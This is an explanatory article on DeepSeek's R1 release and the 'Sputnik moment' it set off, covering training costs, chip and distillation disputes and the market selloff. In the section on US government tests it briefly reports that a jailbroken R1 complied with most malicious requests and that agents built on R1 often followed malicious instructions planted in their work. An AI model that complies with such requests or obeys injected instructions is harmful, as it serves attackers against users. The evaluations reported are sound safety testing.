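# The DeepSeek "Sputnik moment": how a rival's AI success provokes status anxiety, new state programmes and doubts about restraint

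## The January 2025 release and the terms needed to discuss it

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company based in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that solved hard mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, a leading model from the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download R1 for free. Within a week DeepSeek's chatbot was the top free app in Apple's US store. On 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the next day the American chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value than any company on Wall Street had ever lost in a day.

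A Sputnik moment is a rival's visible success that convinces a country it has fallen behind. The phrase refers to October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and shocked Americans who had assumed their country was ahead.

### DeepSeek and High-Flyer

Liang Wenfeng, an engineer born in 1985, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and still runs it. Until then his main business was High-Flyer, a hedge fund he co-founded in 2015, which trades by algorithm using the same family of machine-learning methods that underlies modern AI. This background helps explain how a company that few people outside China had heard of could build a first-rate model. Algorithmic trading firms often own and run data centres, and in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think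 tank in Washington, attribute much of DeepSeek's success to the computers and staff of its parent, High-Flyer.

High-Flyer had reason to branch out because Chinese regulators had cracked down on quantitative trading and the fund had taken losses, though it reportedly still managed $8 billion, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2023 it announced that it would "explore the essence of AGI", or artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could match people across most intellectual work. DeepSeek followed within months as a separate research group. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated interview with Liang, noted in its introduction that High-Flyer fully funded DeepSeek, which had no plans to raise money elsewhere (it has since done so) and had promised to publish all its models. DeepSeek's low prices had already set off a price war among Chinese AI companies.

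Liang had a low public profile and had given only two interviews, both to the Chinese outlet Waves, before state television showed him at a government symposium. He was visibly younger than the academics, officials and state-company executives around him. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a profile from the week of the market fall, treats his invitation to the symposium as a sign of his new standing in Beijing.

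### V3 and its cost figure

On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, the model on which it would build R1, its January release. A language model such as V3 produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It does this using numbers called parameters, or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

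DeepSeek released the model with open weights, which means that anyone with enough hardware can download the trained parameters, run the model and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access. DeepSeek calls its releases "open-source", a broader term that is somewhat overstated because the company did not publish the training data. In *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, a blog entry from the day the paper came out, the programmer Willison (2024) remarked that DeepSeek had described its 14.8 trillion training tokens only as "high-quality and diverse". Publishing weights is also hard to undo, because a company can switch off its own service but cannot recall copies from other people's machines.

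How big a training run was this? Developers measure one by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes (abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters in use per token and by the number of training tokens. For V3 that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Those operations need specialised chips, which US export controls make harder for a Chinese company like DeepSeek to buy. The controls ban exports of the most advanced chips to China and limit sales of the equipment for making them, according to Scientific American's *Why DeepSeek’s AI Model Just Became the Top-Rated App in the U.S.*. According to Yasir Atalan in CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, they were meant to preserve a lead that American companies held partly because they could afford enormous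 amounts of computing. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had built to reduced specifications so that it could be sold in China under the controls of the time.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the training cost of $5.576 million that was later repeated around the world. DeepSeek's researchers estimated it by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Nearly all of that time went on the main training stage, which used a cluster of 2,048 chips for a little under two months. The researchers warned that the estimate covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. These omitted costs soon became a matter of dispute.

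For this money, DeepSeek reported performance comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the frontier models of 2024. A frontier model is one of the most capable in the world at a given date, so a model can lose that status without changing.

### What R1 added

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers, often for thousands of tokens. It may try a method, check the result and start again. GPT-4o and V3, by contrast, begin their answers almost immediately. OpenAI's o1 was the best-known reasoning model, and OpenAI had not published how it trained it.

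DeepSeek published one. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took the base version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a single correct result and coding tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The program gave every answer a reward *r*, and the training procedure then compared that reward with the rest of the group:

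*A* = (*r* − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the model gets 4 of its 16 attempts right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a normalised score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. This stage of training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones, without showing it any example solutions.

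With this method, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, although the training did not reward length, and late in training the word "wait" appeared far more often as the model rechecked its steps. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were unpleasant to read and mixed English with Chinese. The team therefore produced R1 by adding rounds of training on readable examples and on everyday tasks such as writing.

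DeepSeek (2025) advertised R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Guo and colleagues later set it beside the December 2024 version of o1, with these results (all figures are percentages):

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics problems | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming puzzles | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 49.2 | 48.9 |
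| Aider-Polyglot | code editing in several languages | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 30.1 | 47.0 |

"On par" describes the mathematics and most of the programming results fairly, but it is too generous for science questions and wrong for factual recall. The o1 column comes from OpenAI's own reports, because researchers in mainland China had trouble getting access to the model, so a gap of a point or less means very little. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, provided some independent evidence. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and an experimental Google model, after the site adjusted for length and formatting.

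R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and it was only modestly better than V3 at software engineering. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that users could trick it into giving dangerous instructions, and that anyone who retrains a public model may remove its safety training.

The price drew at least as much attention as the scores. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1, about one twenty-seventh as much. What a company charges for answers differs from what it spent on training, and people often confused the two that month. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. It expressly allowed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and released six small models it had made from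 R1 in this way.

### The week that followed

The day after R1 came out, OpenAI announced Stargate, a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure in the United States (*Announcing The Stargate Project*, 2025). The timing was unlucky because news stories could now compare that $500 billion with less than $6 million, even though one was a four-year plan for an industry's buildings and machines and the other was the notional cost of renting hardware for one training run.

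DeepSeek's app had been available since 10 January and was No. 31 in Apple's US ranking two days before it reached the top. Economy Middle East reported that it reached first place on Sunday 26 January, while Dawn, in *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), reported that it passed ChatGPT on Monday 27 January. Because these dates differ, it is unclear whether the app reached first place before or after Andreessen's post. The app's standard model was V3. To use R1, users of DeepSeek's chat service had to choose an option called DeepThink.

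Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote on X that Sunday that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment." Before American markets opened the next morning, Hetzner (2025) had explained the parallel with 1957 in Fortune, in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*. Asian markets were already trading, and Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025) reported that the claim of low training cost was moving shares there along the whole chip supply chain. By the end of the day in New York, Nvidia had lost a record $593 billion in market value, according to Carew, Cooper and Banerjee (2025) in *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*.

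The cost figure behind those trades was a month old. DeepSeek had published it on 26 December in a paper about V3 that specialists such as Willison were reading the same day. By 27 January, people were applying it to R1. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, wrote that DeepSeek's "new" model had taken two months and under $6 million, and in the next sentence reported that it matched or beat o1. The time and cost were those of V3, but the model that matched o1 was R1. The mistake is understandable because R1 is built on V3. The December publication date still makes it harder to explain the trades simply as investors learning that AI had become cheap to train, since they could have learned that a month earlier. By late January they also had a model level with o1 at mathematics, an app that their friends were downloading, and a name for what was happening, none of which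 they had in December.

Newer DeepSeek models have superseded R1. V3.1 overtook it on software-engineering tests in August 2025, and the company released V4 and V4.1 in 2026. The reaction to R1 has lasted longer. The release alarmed investors and politicians, and governments and companies then cited that alarm to support policies, many of which they already wanted. Such policies affect restraint, which here means a decision, alone or by agreement, not to build or release AI as fast as one could. None of these steps automatically leads to the next. DeepSeek had published the same $5.576 million figure with V3 in December 2024, and no comparable alarm followed.

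## Disputes over DeepSeek's training cost, chips and use of other models' outputs

The alarm of January 2025 rested on the belief that a small Chinese company had matched the best American work by its own efforts, with second-rate chips and very little money. Within days critics were arguing that DeepSeek had spent far more than $5.576 million, held chips that export controls should have kept from it, and trained its models on the outputs of American ones. Some of these objections are correct and some are plausible but unproven. A few concern later models and have little bearing on R1.

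### What the $5.576 million covered

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek's researchers split the cost of V3 by stage:

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Further training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to answer questions and follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
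| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Outsiders can check these hours against other details in the paper. DeepSeek reported that its 2,048 chips took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 chip-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives the 2.66 million hours in the first row. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same calculation and puts the cost of the main stage at about $5.3 million. The training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations is also consistent with these hours. Over 2.664 million chip-hours, each chip would have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is ordinary for a large training run.

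All this shows only that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in the days after the market fall, Dario Amodei took the figure at face value, though he noted that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as many tokens, the run would have cost about twice as much, and nobody could tell from the published weights.

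DeepSeek openly left out the cost of earlier research and trial experiments. The table also has no line for the cost of an early, internal model of the R1 series, though V3 learned partly from that model's outputs in the last stage of its training.

DeepSeek first disclosed the cost of training R1 itself in September 2025, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. The reasoning training cost $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. A commentary, *China's AI Model Lands on Nature Cover!*, lists 198 hours of training for R1-Zero and 80 for R1 on 512 H800 chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $285,000, nearly all of the $294,000.

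R1 and its base model together cost about $5.9 million in chip time, excluding the research behind them. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared the $294,000 with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that "foundational model training" had cost "much more" than $100 million. This comparison is mistaken because Altman was talking about the expensive first stage of training, while the $294,000 covered only the cheap second stage.

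### How the design saved computation

The training run was cheap partly because DeepSeek's engineers had reduced the computation it required. The largest saving came from a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. V3 contains many small sub-networks, the experts, and a router that sends each token to the eight experts it scores highest. A shared part of the network also handles every token. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 18 times the computation, though that overstates the saving, since a much smaller dense model could probably have matched V3.

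With this design, the router may come to favour a few experts, leaving the others badly trained and the chips that hold them idle. DeepSeek addressed this by slightly lowering an overloaded expert's score after each training step and raising an underused one's. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that the architecture did not appear suddenly, tracing its basic idea through a Google translation system of 2020 and the Mixtral model of January 2024 to DeepSeek's own paper of that month.

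Another change reduced memory use. While a language model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token so far. V3 compresses them into one short vector and reconstructs them when needed. *How DeepSeek Did It* gives a figure of 70 kilobytes per token, against 516 for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. For a text of 100,000 tokens, that is 7 gigabytes instead of about 52. The saving matters most when people use the model, so it helps to explain R1's low prices more than the $5.576 million training cost figure.

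DeepSeek also did most of the heavy multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as using 16-bit numbers. These shorter numbers cover a narrow range, and one unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values scaled with it. The engineers therefore scaled the numbers in small groups (of 128 for the signals passing through the network) and added up the products at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error in a 16-bit run.

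The last difficulty was the H800's links between chips, which Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the export controls. Passing data between machines during V3's training took about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek rearranged the schedule so that the chips did both at once, and the slow links then added little to the training time. The export controls directly shaped this part of the engineering, but they did not produce the mixture of experts, which DeepSeek would have had good reason to use with any chips.

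### DeepSeek's total spending and the trend in costs

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total spending came on 31 January 2025 from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) set out to replace the headline figure with a "true training cost". They put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million. *DeepSeek's True Training Cost* (2025) quotes a summary of the fleet, which lists about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s (the full-strength version) and an unstated number of H20s, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market.

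The estimate of $1.6 billion and DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million can both be right, so the nearly 300-fold gap does not show that DeepSeek understated its costs. The larger number is the purchase price of machines that last for years and that also served research and High-Flyer's financial modelling, while the smaller one is a notional rent for 2,048 of their chips over two months. The estimate is more useful for judging how much computing capacity DeepSeek had for the experiments it did not count. If all 50,000 chips had been as good as an H800, they could have supplied the hours of the V3 run in under three days, so a company with anything like that fleet could have run a great many failed attempts.

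Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of DeepSeek's American competitors, used the same reported 50,000 chips and priced them at around $1 billion. This is no independent confirmation of SemiAnalysis, since he was relying on its count. His more original argument was that even the $5.576 million was unremarkable. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, and he guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train nine to twelve months earlier. V3 was also somewhat worse, by a factor of about two in the computation needed to reach its level. On Amodei's numbers, then, an ordinary developer in late 2024 should have been able to train something like V3 for

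4 × 2 = 8 times less

than the American models of a year before. If Sonnet cost $40 million, that means $5 million, and V3 was slightly dearer than the trend.

The conclusion depends on two guesses. Amodei also cited a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold progress a year, which left out better hardware and other efficiency gains. At that rate the expected cost is about $12 million, twice DeepSeek's figure of $6 million for V3. He was probably right that 1.68 had become too low, but nobody had measured the trend well enough to place V3 exactly on it. He also had an interest in the answer, as a competitor and as a campaigner for stricter chip controls. Still, the popular comparison between DeepSeek's $6 million and the "billions" of its American rivals is wrong, because Sonnet had not cost billions either.

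He called V3 a real innovation, much more interesting than R1, and observed that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected fall in cost. "This has never happened before and is geopolitically significant," he wrote. If he was right about the trend, the news in January was mainly about who had achieved the lower cost.

### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek named the H800 chip in both papers. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China under the export controls of October 2022, until the US government banned those sales a year later. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*, Nvidia confirmed that it had delivered DeepSeek's H800s before the restrictions took effect. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had used A100s, an older chip, in preparatory work on a smaller model. The H20, which was still legal to sell to China in January 2025,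 is less efficient for training than for running a finished model.

The smuggling charge centres on the H100, which export controls had barred from China since its release. Amodei therefore reasoned that any H100s DeepSeek held must have been smuggled, and he thought it very likely that some had been. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek's advances were "fully export control compliant". The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Nvidia could vouch for the chips named in the papers, whereas the figure of 10,000 H100s comes from an outside estimate of DeepSeek's whole fleet.

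On 16 April 2025, members of both parties on the US House Select Committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" to national security in their report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, and accused it of sending Americans' data to China and censoring its answers. They were cautious about chips, writing that the model "appears to be powered by" advanced Nvidia chips and "reportedly" used tens of thousands that were by then restricted. A chip restricted in April 2025 may have been legal when DeepSeek bought it.

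The committee's press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), raised the number to over 60,000 chips that "may have been obtained" in breach of the controls. Nine days later, the committee's newsletter, *The Select* (2025), stated without that qualification that suppliers had illicitly diverted Nvidia chips to DeepSeek through shell companies and other intermediaries. Yet the committee was still looking for evidence. It had asked Nvidia for records of its sales to China and Southeast Asia to find out whether and how this had happened, and *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) described an investigation of Nvidia that was about to begin.

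John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, used Nvidia's documents to make a different accusation in January 2026. He wrote to the commerce secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get near-frontier performance out of its H800 chips (House Select Committee on China (2026)). Nvidia's stated reason was to promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel" and improve its own products. Moolenaar accepted that DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist at the time and that Nvidia had treated it as an ordinary customer.

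His letter quotes two passages from Nvidia's records to show how much Nvidia's help achieved. One credits an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives the 2.788 million H800 hours. Both appear word for word in DeepSeek's public paper on V3, and Nvidia's staff may have copied them from there. If so, the passages don't show how much Nvidia contributed or provide an independent check on the hours.

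Similar disputes surround the V4 models of 2026, over newer Nvidia chips and chips made by the Chinese company Huawei. Proof that V4 runs on Huawei chips would not show which chips were used to train it, because the weights are open and anyone can run the model on suitable hardware. US government testers, for example, ran it on Nvidia's H200 and B200.

### The distillation accusations

Distillation usually means training a new model to imitate a stronger model's answers, but the stronger model can also grade answers that the new model has written, with the grades used as the reward in reinforcement learning. Neither method requires the stronger model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own models. The American companies object to distillation by competitors, which their terms of service forbid.

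OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1 came out, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In April 2025 the House committee published a statement from an unnamed OpenAI executive that an internal review had found DeepSeek employees extracting "reasoning outputs" from OpenAI's models to copy their abilities more cheaply. The committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. CyberScoop noted the irony that OpenAI was defending lawsuits over copyrighted material in its training data.

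The accusations then grew more detailed. In a memo to the committee in February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work and said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters wrote that DeepSeek and High-Flyer did not immediately comment. Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gave the first figures for the practice. Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies, including just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

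Anthropic based its attribution on technical records of the requests, payment details and timing shared between accounts, and in some cases other companies' observations. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. Some of the requests asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step or to grade answers against a set of criteria. Others asked for inoffensive ways of answering politically sensitive questions.

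The 150,000 exchanges would amount to 1.5 billion tokens at a generous 10,000 tokens each, or one ten-thousandth of V3's training text. But the last stages of training use far less data than the first and have a large effect on how a model behaves, so a small, well-chosen set could matter. The dates are a more serious difficulty, because Anthropic did not date DeepSeek's campaign or say which model it was used for, and OpenAI's 2026 memo concerned R1's successor. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed a much larger number of exchanges to DeepSeek, more than 12.1 million, but that figure covers 14 days in July 2026, a year and a half after R1's release.

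In documents accompanying the Nature paper, DeepSeek's researchers stated that R1's success had not depended on training on rivals' outputs. This claim is narrower than a denial that they had ever used any. It has some experimental support, because R1-Zero improved at mathematics without example solutions to imitate. However, that result does not show whether V3, the base model, was trained on rivals' outputs. DeepSeek has not published V3's training text, and any large collection of recent web pages will contain answers that people have copied from ChatGPT. Even a clear trace of OpenAI's style in DeepSeek's models would therefore not prove that anyone had put it there deliberately.

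The US government adopted the companies' case during 2026. In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets, and the presidential science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)). China's embassy called the charge "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the national cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek and five other companies. The agencies dated the companies' use of distillation to "at least late 2024" and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it (ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026)). They called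 distillation the core of the six companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop.

China's commerce ministry responded the next day, calling the claims groundless and describing distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the claims as a pretext to act against Chinese companies. The ministry's point about the technique is fair, but it does not answer the charge of taking outputs without permission.

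The most important detail in the advisory is the phrase "late 2024", since DeepSeek was training V3 that November and December. But the advisory applies that date to Chinese companies in general. Just Security concluded from the February 2026 disclosures that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may well be true of the 2026 models, but the published evidence does not establish how much output from American models DeepSeek used for V3 and R1, or how much worse they would have been without it.

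### What US government tests found

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST published the results as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model also did work of similar quality for 35% less on average. R1's well-known price advantage was based on the price per token, whereas CAISI measured the cost of performing the tasks.

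The safety results were worse. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's refusals, the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1, meaning programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The Commerce Department presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to treat its wording with caution. Part of the comparison was also uneven, because it matched a model from January with others from the summer, but neither problem explains the gap in compliance with malicious requests.

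CAISI's second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), is more measured in tone and more informative. Some of its scores, in per cent:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond | graduate-level science | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairs to real software | 81 | 79 | 74 |
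| PortBench (not public) | translation of programs between languages | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | abstract puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity exercises | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 nearly keeps up on well-known public tests but falls well behind on the two whose questions developers cannot see. To combine the scores, CAISI used a method from school testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On its scale, each 200-point gain triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. CAISI placed V4 level with GPT-5, a model about eight months older, while DeepSeek's own results had put it level with models about two months old. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it is less likely to have picked them to make V4 look bad.

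One would expect this pattern if Kratsios were right that distilled abilities are shallow, but also if DeepSeek had merely tuned its model to popular tests, so the pattern cannot settle the argument about distillation. The cost comparison had turned in DeepSeek's favour, with V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

The measured lag of eight months is close to Amodei's judgement that V3 had matched American models seven to ten months older. His estimate is a competitor's opinion, but together the two figures suggest that DeepSeek's overall lag changed little between the end of 2024 and the spring of 2026. R1 was the exception, arriving about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, when, according to Amodei, reasoning training was so new that several companies could get large gains from it cheaply.

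### Which claims are settled, and which would matter most

The $5.576 million was DeepSeek's estimate of the cost of chip time for one training run, not the cost of building the company's technology. The efficiency methods are real, and other developers can study them. Nobody has produced evidence that the H800 chips named in the papers reached DeepSeek illegally.

DeepSeek most likely had access to tens of thousands of chips, although the public estimates rely heavily on SemiAnalysis. V3's cost was probably close to the existing trend. DeepSeek's staff probably distilled American models at some point, since OpenAI and Anthropic each reported it from their own records and the company has not publicly rebutted the details.

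The unresolved claims are that DeepSeek held smuggled H100s, that V3 or R1 depended on American outputs, and that banned chips trained V4.

The exact number of chips would matter little, because DeepSeek was a well-equipped laboratory whether it had 30,000 or 60,000. Proof of smuggling would matter more, because it would show that officials had failed to enforce the export controls, rather than that engineers had overcome them.

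Of these disputes, the one over whether DeepSeek depended on American models' outputs most affects how the episode should be interpreted. If DeepSeek could reach the frontier only by learning from models already there, an American decision to slow down would slow DeepSeek too, and R1 showed how quickly a follower can copy. If DeepSeek could get there alone, American restraint might let it take the lead. The R1-Zero experiment supports the second interpretation for the reasoning stage, but only DeepSeek is in a position to know whether V3, the underlying model, depended on American outputs.

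## Why share prices fell and what investors were reacting to

Nvidia's shares closed almost 17% lower on Monday 27 January 2025. Carew, Cooper and Banerjee of Reuters put the loss in market value at $592.7 billion, while a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore put it at $589 billion. Both agencies reported the same fall in share price, so they probably multiplied it by slightly different share counts. A 0.6% difference between the counts would explain the gap.

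Either figure was more than double the previous one-day record, Nvidia's own loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. The new record was due in good part to Nvidia's size, since its shares had fallen by a larger percentage in a single day in March 2020.

### What fell and what rose

The losses spread along the whole chain of companies that expected to profit from building AI data centres. These are some of the closing changes:

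| Company | Main connection with AI | Change on 27 January |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | electricity | −28% |
| GE Vernova | turbines and grid equipment | −21.5% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | −20.8% |
| Marvell | chips | −19.1% |
| Broadcom | chips | −17.4% |
| Nvidia | chips | −17.0% |
| SoftBank (Japan) | investment in AI companies | −8.3% |
| ASML (Netherlands) | chipmaking machines | −7% |
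| Alphabet | AI models, cloud services | −4.2% |
| Microsoft | cloud services, stake in OpenAI | −2.1% |
| Amazon | cloud services | +0.2% |
| Meta | AI models for its own products | +1.9% |
| Apple | phones and computers that run AI | +3.3% |

The Philadelphia index of semiconductor shares had its worst day since March 2020, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff*. Shares in Texas Pacific Land, a land company, had doubled in 2024 on hopes of data centres in West Texas, but were down over 11% by mid-afternoon, McKenna reported. The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek turns tech, Wall Street upside down* (2025) put the combined losses of chip, power and infrastructure companies at more than $1 trillion.

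Yet the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 1.5%. *AI Stock Rout* (Hansen and Alpert, 2025) reports that large companies with modest valuations gained 1.69% on average. Investors were selling one kind of company much more heavily than American shares as a whole.

Nvidia rose almost 9% on Tuesday, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US* (2025). The rise started from a lower price, so it recovered a little over two-fifths of Monday's loss.

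### The belief that chip demand was safe

Before January, the case for owning Nvidia was roughly that models improve with more computing power, so a developer that wants to stay at the frontier must keep buying chips, and so must its rivals. Nvidia sells the best chips, reportedly at gross margins above 90% for the most advanced, so this demand turns into profit. The chips also need buildings and electricity, so investors came to see a Texas power company as an AI investment too. They expected the chip buyers to earn their money back eventually because few others could afford to compete.

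R1 seemed to undermine this reasoning in two ways. If DeepSeek had matched o1 for the $6 million that newspapers were quoting, good models needed far fewer chips than investors had assumed. And if a little-known company could do it, heavy spending no longer kept competitors out. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy described the January reaction as a response to news about AI's "production function", the relation between what developers put in and what they get out. The pattern of losses fits this well, since it included power companies, which do not compete with DeepSeek but lose business if data centres need less electricity.

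But cheaper models did not necessarily mean weaker demand for chips. A method that achieves the same performance with fewer chips may also help a developer with many chips build a better model, in which case the race for the frontier continues as before. Efficiency had also been improving for years while spending on chips rose. Morningstar's Brian Colello, whom Hansen and Alpert quoted, thought demand for AI chips still exceeded supply and kept his estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share.

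### The Jevons argument

Other analysts went further and argued that cheap AI would increase the demand for chips. They relied on the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but cheaper steam power led people to use so many more engines that total consumption rose.

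The effect depends on how strongly use responds to price. Suppose an efficiency gain cuts the number of chips needed for each task by a factor *k*, and the price of the task falls in proportion. Let *ε* be the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which use grows for each 1% fall in price. If *ε* stays constant, use grows by a factor *k*^*ε*, and total chip demand changes by

*k*^*ε* / *k* = *k*^(*ε* − 1).

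If AI becomes ten times more efficient and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, use roughly triples and chip demand falls to about a third. With an elasticity of 1.5, use grows about 32-fold and chip demand triples. The Jevons effect therefore appears only when elasticity is above 1, and in January 2025 nobody had a good estimate of that elasticity for AI.

Analysts quoted in Confino (2025), *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, were still confident. Ed Mills of the investment bank Raymond James thought the efficiency gain would act as "an accelerant for AI workloads", and Jefferies called the fall "largely overdone" in a note. Their argument that the total amount of computing would grow was plausible, but Nvidia could still lose if competitors took some of the growing market or forced down its margins.

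Later spending and sales favoured the optimists. Fitzgerald (2026) calculated in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta made over $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They planned to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year, nearly three times their 2024 total. Nvidia reported that its revenue grew from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $115.8 billion in the three months to October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres.

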